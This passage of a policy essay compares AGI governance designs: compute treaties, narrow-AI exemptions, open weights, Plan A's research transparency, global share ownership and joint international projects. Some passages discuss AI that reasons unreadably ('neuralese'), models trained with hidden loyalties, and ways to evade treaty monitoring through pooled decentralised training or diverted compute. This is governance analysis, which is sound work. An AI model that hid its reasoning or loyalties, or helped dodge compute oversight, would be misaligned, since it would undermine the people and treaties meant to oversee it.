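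Goertzel accepts that large holders can capture this kind of voting. He would give some weight to participants' reputations and set constitutional limits on what a majority could do, but he calls capture "a live, unsolved engineering problem".

Bittensor, the network that hosted the Covenant-72B run, shows how hard it can be to tell who is in control. Computer owners compete there to do AI work and earn a token called TAO (Fortune, 2025). Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, a month after announcing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). TAO fell 15% before partly recovering. Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects, but Steeves denied having the power to do so (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies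 suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*).

If Dare is right, one person could punish a leading developer on a network that supposedly had no ruler. Even if Steeves is right instead, one developer's departure sharply cut the value of the tokens that paid everyone else. The network survived the dispute, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger model without the original team.

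### Who would pay for harm

Aguirre's liability rules would let a victim recover the whole loss from any company responsible for an AI system. For a model trained on 330 scattered computers, that could mean suing a hobbyist who contributed one graphics card and could not cover the loss. If courts excused small contributors, the victim might have no one to sue.

A dispute inside Goertzel's alliance shows how this could happen. According to Unchained, Fetch.ai's chief executive accused Ocean Protocol of improperly transferring tokens and offered $250,000 for information about a wallet belonging to OceanDAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions through rules and votes on a blockchain. A Fetch company and three token holders then sued in New York in November 2025. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* reports that they accused Ocean and its founders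 of misleading people about how independent OceanDAO was. A court has to decide whether that is true. The plaintiffs named the founders and two companies as well as the DAO, so identifiable people could answer the claim.

Courts can sometimes hold a DAO itself responsible. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, to pay about $644,000 and close its website. Such an order is easier to enforce against a group that has money and a website than against one that has only a model running on its members' computers.

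Under Goertzel's plans, at least some organisations could be sued. He is setting up OpenBGI, a company paired with a non-profit, to sell services that run on the network. A law could require a business like this to accept liability for the whole system and carry insurance, but the business would then want enough control over the network to limit its risk.

### Scattered chips and concentrated computing

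*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train over the internet with no central control. The companies are easier to inspect because their sites are still large and have one owner.

Community training could undermine a treaty with low limits. Scher and colleagues' halt agreement permits each owner 16 H100-equivalents, so twenty owners could pool 320 and reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months without any of them exceeding the chip limit. Such a run is realistic, since Covenant-72B had up to twenty participants at a time. Inspectors would have to look for cooperation between owners as well as for large groups of chips.

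Governments would have some clues for detecting decentralised training. Covenant's participants found one another through a public blockchain, relied on a validator to select their contributions, and exchanged those contributions through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. A government could monitor or close such services. A secret group could use its own servers instead, but it would have more trouble recruiting strangers.

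The main counter-argument is that a few organisations will still control most of the computing power needed for frontier AI. Large companies have little reason to train over the public internet when they can build more efficient data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build sites of several gigawatts first. Either way, the company would own the model and the chips.

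Goertzel answers that Hyperon will not need so much computing power. But if open-source software can produce AGI on ordinary computers, a company with a large data centre can download it too and run many more copies. The network would keep its lead only if its participants' shared knowledge helped more than the company's extra chips, which nobody has yet shown.

For now, decentralised training is a much greater threat to a limit of 10^24 FLOP than to one near the frontier. That could change even if the networks of computers used for it stop growing. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, and the improvements also work for decentralised training, a run using as much compute as Covenant-72B's could match today's GPT-6 Astra in a little over four years.

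## Combining the three approaches

Governments could sign a treaty that limits the most capable models, exempt narrow AI from it, and let companies publish models below the limit. But each approach depends on controls that another may remove, so some combinations work much better than others.

### A treaty with open weights

A treaty that limits capability has to judge a model when its developer releases it, but people can keep improving a published model for years, using methods that nobody had invented when it came out. A company that hosts its model privately can test each improvement before customers get it. Published models therefore need more room below the ceiling:

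capability at release + largest later gain ≤ ceiling

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but differed by 22 points in capability, which gives a rough idea of how large the gain could be. If the ceiling were 150 and outsiders could add as much as OpenAI did, a published model could score no more than 128.

Outsiders would probably add less, because a treaty would also limit their chips. But removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that thousands of models without safeguards already circulate.

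A shared ceiling could also eliminate the warning time that closed models now provide. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that aligned closed models could use their lead over open ones to warn people and prepare defences. That lead lasts only while closed models keep improving. If a treaty capped all models at the same level, open ones would soon catch up. A lower ceiling for open models would preserve the lead.

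Under Plan A, governments would ban further advanced open-weight models, although the AI Futures Project told a critic that the plan would still work acceptably without the ban. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the plan, warns that leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. It says neither is necessarily fatal, but expects that weights will have to be secured once models match top human experts. A treaty is therefore compatible with the open release of weaker models, as long as governments can widen the safety margin when outsiders' methods improve.

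Decentralised training is harder to fit in because, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) pointed out, it does not need the large data centres that much AI policy relies on monitoring. A treaty could license networks that register their runs and admit inspectors, but it would have to ban any that do not.

### A treaty with an exemption for narrow AI

A limit of 10^24 FLOP with no exemptions would stop anyone from training another DNA model as large as Evo 2. An exemption would let that research continue, but it would also give developers a way to hide general training. A company with 10,000 H100s for designing proteins could secretly divert 5% of their computing and reach 10^24 FLOP in 58 days.

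A developer might even do the training run openly and describe the model as a medical assistant. The textbooks, case notes and conversations used to train it would also teach it a good deal about other subjects. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the training data as well as count the chips.

A treaty and narrow AI are the easiest pair to combine if the treaty exempts only models trained solely on DNA, protein structures or weather measurements. Inspectors would already be visiting the data centres, and they could easily police this exemption because such data looks nothing like English. A sealed audit environment might confirm that the files contained no ordinary text without revealing a drug company's secrets. But the exemption would exclude the coding and research assistants that many businesses want most.

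### Narrow AI with openness

Publishing the weights of narrow tools makes patchwork AGI harder to detect. When companies host specialised agents as online services, each company can see how often a customer's software calls its agent and can cut off suspicious customers. If the weights are public, one person can run all the agents on private computers, where no supplier can see them working together. A regulator that discovered a dangerous combination could not withdraw any of the agents in it.

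Openness also makes it harder to keep tools from becoming agents. Under Aguirre's rule, a capable published language model would already count as autonomous.

The risk is smaller for models that do not work in ordinary language. For example, a protein predictor cannot take instructions from a coordinator preparing a tax case. Agents that read and write English can easily pass work to one another. Governments could encourage open scientific models while requiring companies to host capable language agents rather than release them. Supporters of openness would object that the public would still depend on those companies for the most useful systems.

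### Plan A's public research

Plan A combines a treaty with a limited form of openness. Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if developers publish their research and progress slows, other companies and countries will naturally catch up. Several would then have models of similar ability, and no single company or president would control them all.

The public would see nearly all the code, experiments and results from frontier research, but not the model weights or much of the training data. Anyone could also buy computing time inside the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. To protect the weights, the centres would send out no more than about one megabyte a second, and a public archive would keep a copy of everything they sent.

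That cap is weaker than it sounds. At one megabyte a second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 16 days. A model would have to be about 450 times as large for copying to take 20 years. The public archive would help more, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research.

Publication would reduce the incentive to make secret breakthroughs. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid it, but each company fears that a rival will use it to get ahead. If everyone could see and copy the method, a company would gain little by developing it first.

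It would also make hidden loyalties harder to build into a model. A company or government could train a model to secretly favour its interests, which would be especially dangerous if armies or courts relied on the model. Public records of training would let outsiders look for evidence of this. A METR researcher writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence contrasts this with present practice. To assess the risks at AI companies, METR had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group of its staff could discuss the answers.

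Public records would not completely rule out hidden loyalties, because most of the training data would stay private and only AI systems could inspect it. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project argues that code and data are easier to audit than weights. Some readers disagree, and one points out that weights become more informative as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. Letting outside auditors also test the weights inside the data centre would be safer than relying on public records or weight tests alone.

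The main cost is that covert projects could read the research too. The plan's designers compare three levels of secrecy and give rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Option | What people outside the data centres would see | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both countries have approved, with some parts removed | 47% |
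| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, since researchers and auditors cannot leave or send messages out | 14% |

They reply that Plan A relies on larger training runs. *Additional research for Plan A* says that algorithms spread to covert projects, "but compute doesn't". Suppose developers would normally make 100 equally useful discoveries. Total transparency would leak 67 of them, and filtered transparency would leak 47. If developers made only 50 discoveries, total transparency would leak about 34, fewer than the 47 leaked under filtered transparency at the normal rate. For total transparency to leak as few as algorithmic security would, developers could make only 21.

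This reply is weaker if one discovery matters far more than the rest. A much more efficient way to learn might let people build dangerous AI on modest hardware, and governments could not recall the idea after publication. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that such leaps have been rare and that there is no reason to expect Plan A to make them more common. But even a 3% chance of such a leap each year adds up to about 26% over a decade, and Plan A could raise that chance by giving many more researchers access to frontier work.

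Companies would also lose valuable secrets, and some might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them publicly. The AI Futures Project still prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, but it says the plan could work with the filtered version. The METR researcher expects governments will most likely have to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors.

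Publishing research does not determine who controls the computers that run the models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that under Plan A, governments could monitor nearly everything people do with AI. The plan would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve customers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their requests, while up to 100 billion could operate without that guarantee. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan could allow far more private use. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

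### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership of AGI companies instead of the technology itself. People, pension funds and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more companies. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate them but promise not to seize them or force foreign investors out. Foreign governments might also get keys to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough of those governments sent regular approval.

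Bostrom hopes that foreign leaders with a share of the profits would have less reason to sabotage an American project or race against it. The model could also start quickly, because it uses existing company law and private money.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare how evenly different models would spread the benefits. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. Global share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90–0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's model would therefore be only slightly less unequal than the American project.

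Control could be much more concentrated than profit. In one example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, their owners would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely.

The model does not limit the speed of development. A single company with a large lead could pause for safety work, but several competing companies would still have reason to race. Bostrom does not choose between these two arrangements and relies on governments to set safety rules. Wide ownership could make those rules harder to pass, since the investors who protect a company from seizure would also lose money if regulators stopped its work.

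Rival states might build their own AGI even if they owned shares, because the United States could still refuse to sell them the most capable systems. Bostrom accepts this but thinks they would have even more reason to compete with a purely American project.

Governments have begun to discuss a narrower form of ownership. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that senior American officials had discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had suggested OpenAI might give the government shares. Shares held only by the US government would do little to reassure China.

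### One joint project

Several governments could instead build AGI together and ban frontier training elsewhere. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests copying Intelsat, the organisation that built and owned a global satellite network. Its member countries invested in it, received a return and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a version with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could therefore veto any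 major decision, as could any four other founders acting together.

All the founders would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. If engineers could make it work, each would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use the weights without the consent of six founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI.

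The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. AGI might arrive sooner as a result, but Forethought would accept that in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses. Countries that stopped their own frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its profits, while others would lose AI-related trade.

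China is the main difficulty. It could join later, but Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Chinese leaders might see the project as an American attempt to lock in a lead, much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan. Bostrom notes that Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a rival network, Intersputnik.

Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, could keep its work secret with staff from many countries. Plan A would have less to keep secret because it publishes the research, but it would still have to guard the weights.

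A purely American project would be simpler to set up but would share much less. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should create one, but recommends safeguards if it does. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block new training, and staff could trigger emergency pauses. The project would also develop ways to verify an international agreement, which would make a later treaty easier. Until there was a treaty, other countries would have to trust American officials to stop when they should.

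### The designs compared

The table shows how each design deals with states that cheat or refuse to take part, general AI that emerges from narrow or approved systems, and the spread of systems that nobody can control.

| Design | What it shares | Non-compliance | Indirect arrival of AGI | Uncontrolled systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with open weights below a lower ceiling | Knowledge and access to weaker models | Inspection helps, but published models give covert projects a start | Chip limits restrict retraining more than combinations | Less dangerous if the safety margin is large enough |
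| Treaty with a narrow-AI exemption | Access to narrow tools | Exempt data centres need inspection too | Likely if the exemption covers language agents | Needs separate rules on publishing weights |
| Open narrow tools without a treaty | Knowledge and access to tools | Nothing restrains other states | Users can combine tools unseen | Nobody can recall the tools |
| Plan A with public research | Knowledge and access to frontier models | Inspection helps, but leaked ideas speed up covert projects | Monitoring helps, but approved models could still combine | Weights stay private, but published methods spread |
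| Open global investment | Profit and some control | Rivals may still build AGI | Depends on the host government's rules | Depends on company security |
| Joint international project | Profit, access and some control | Binds members, but outsiders may race | A ban on frontier training would not stop combinations | Divided weights make theft harder |
| American government project | Very little | Rivals have strong reasons to race | Needs separate limits on systems outside the project | Depends on government security |
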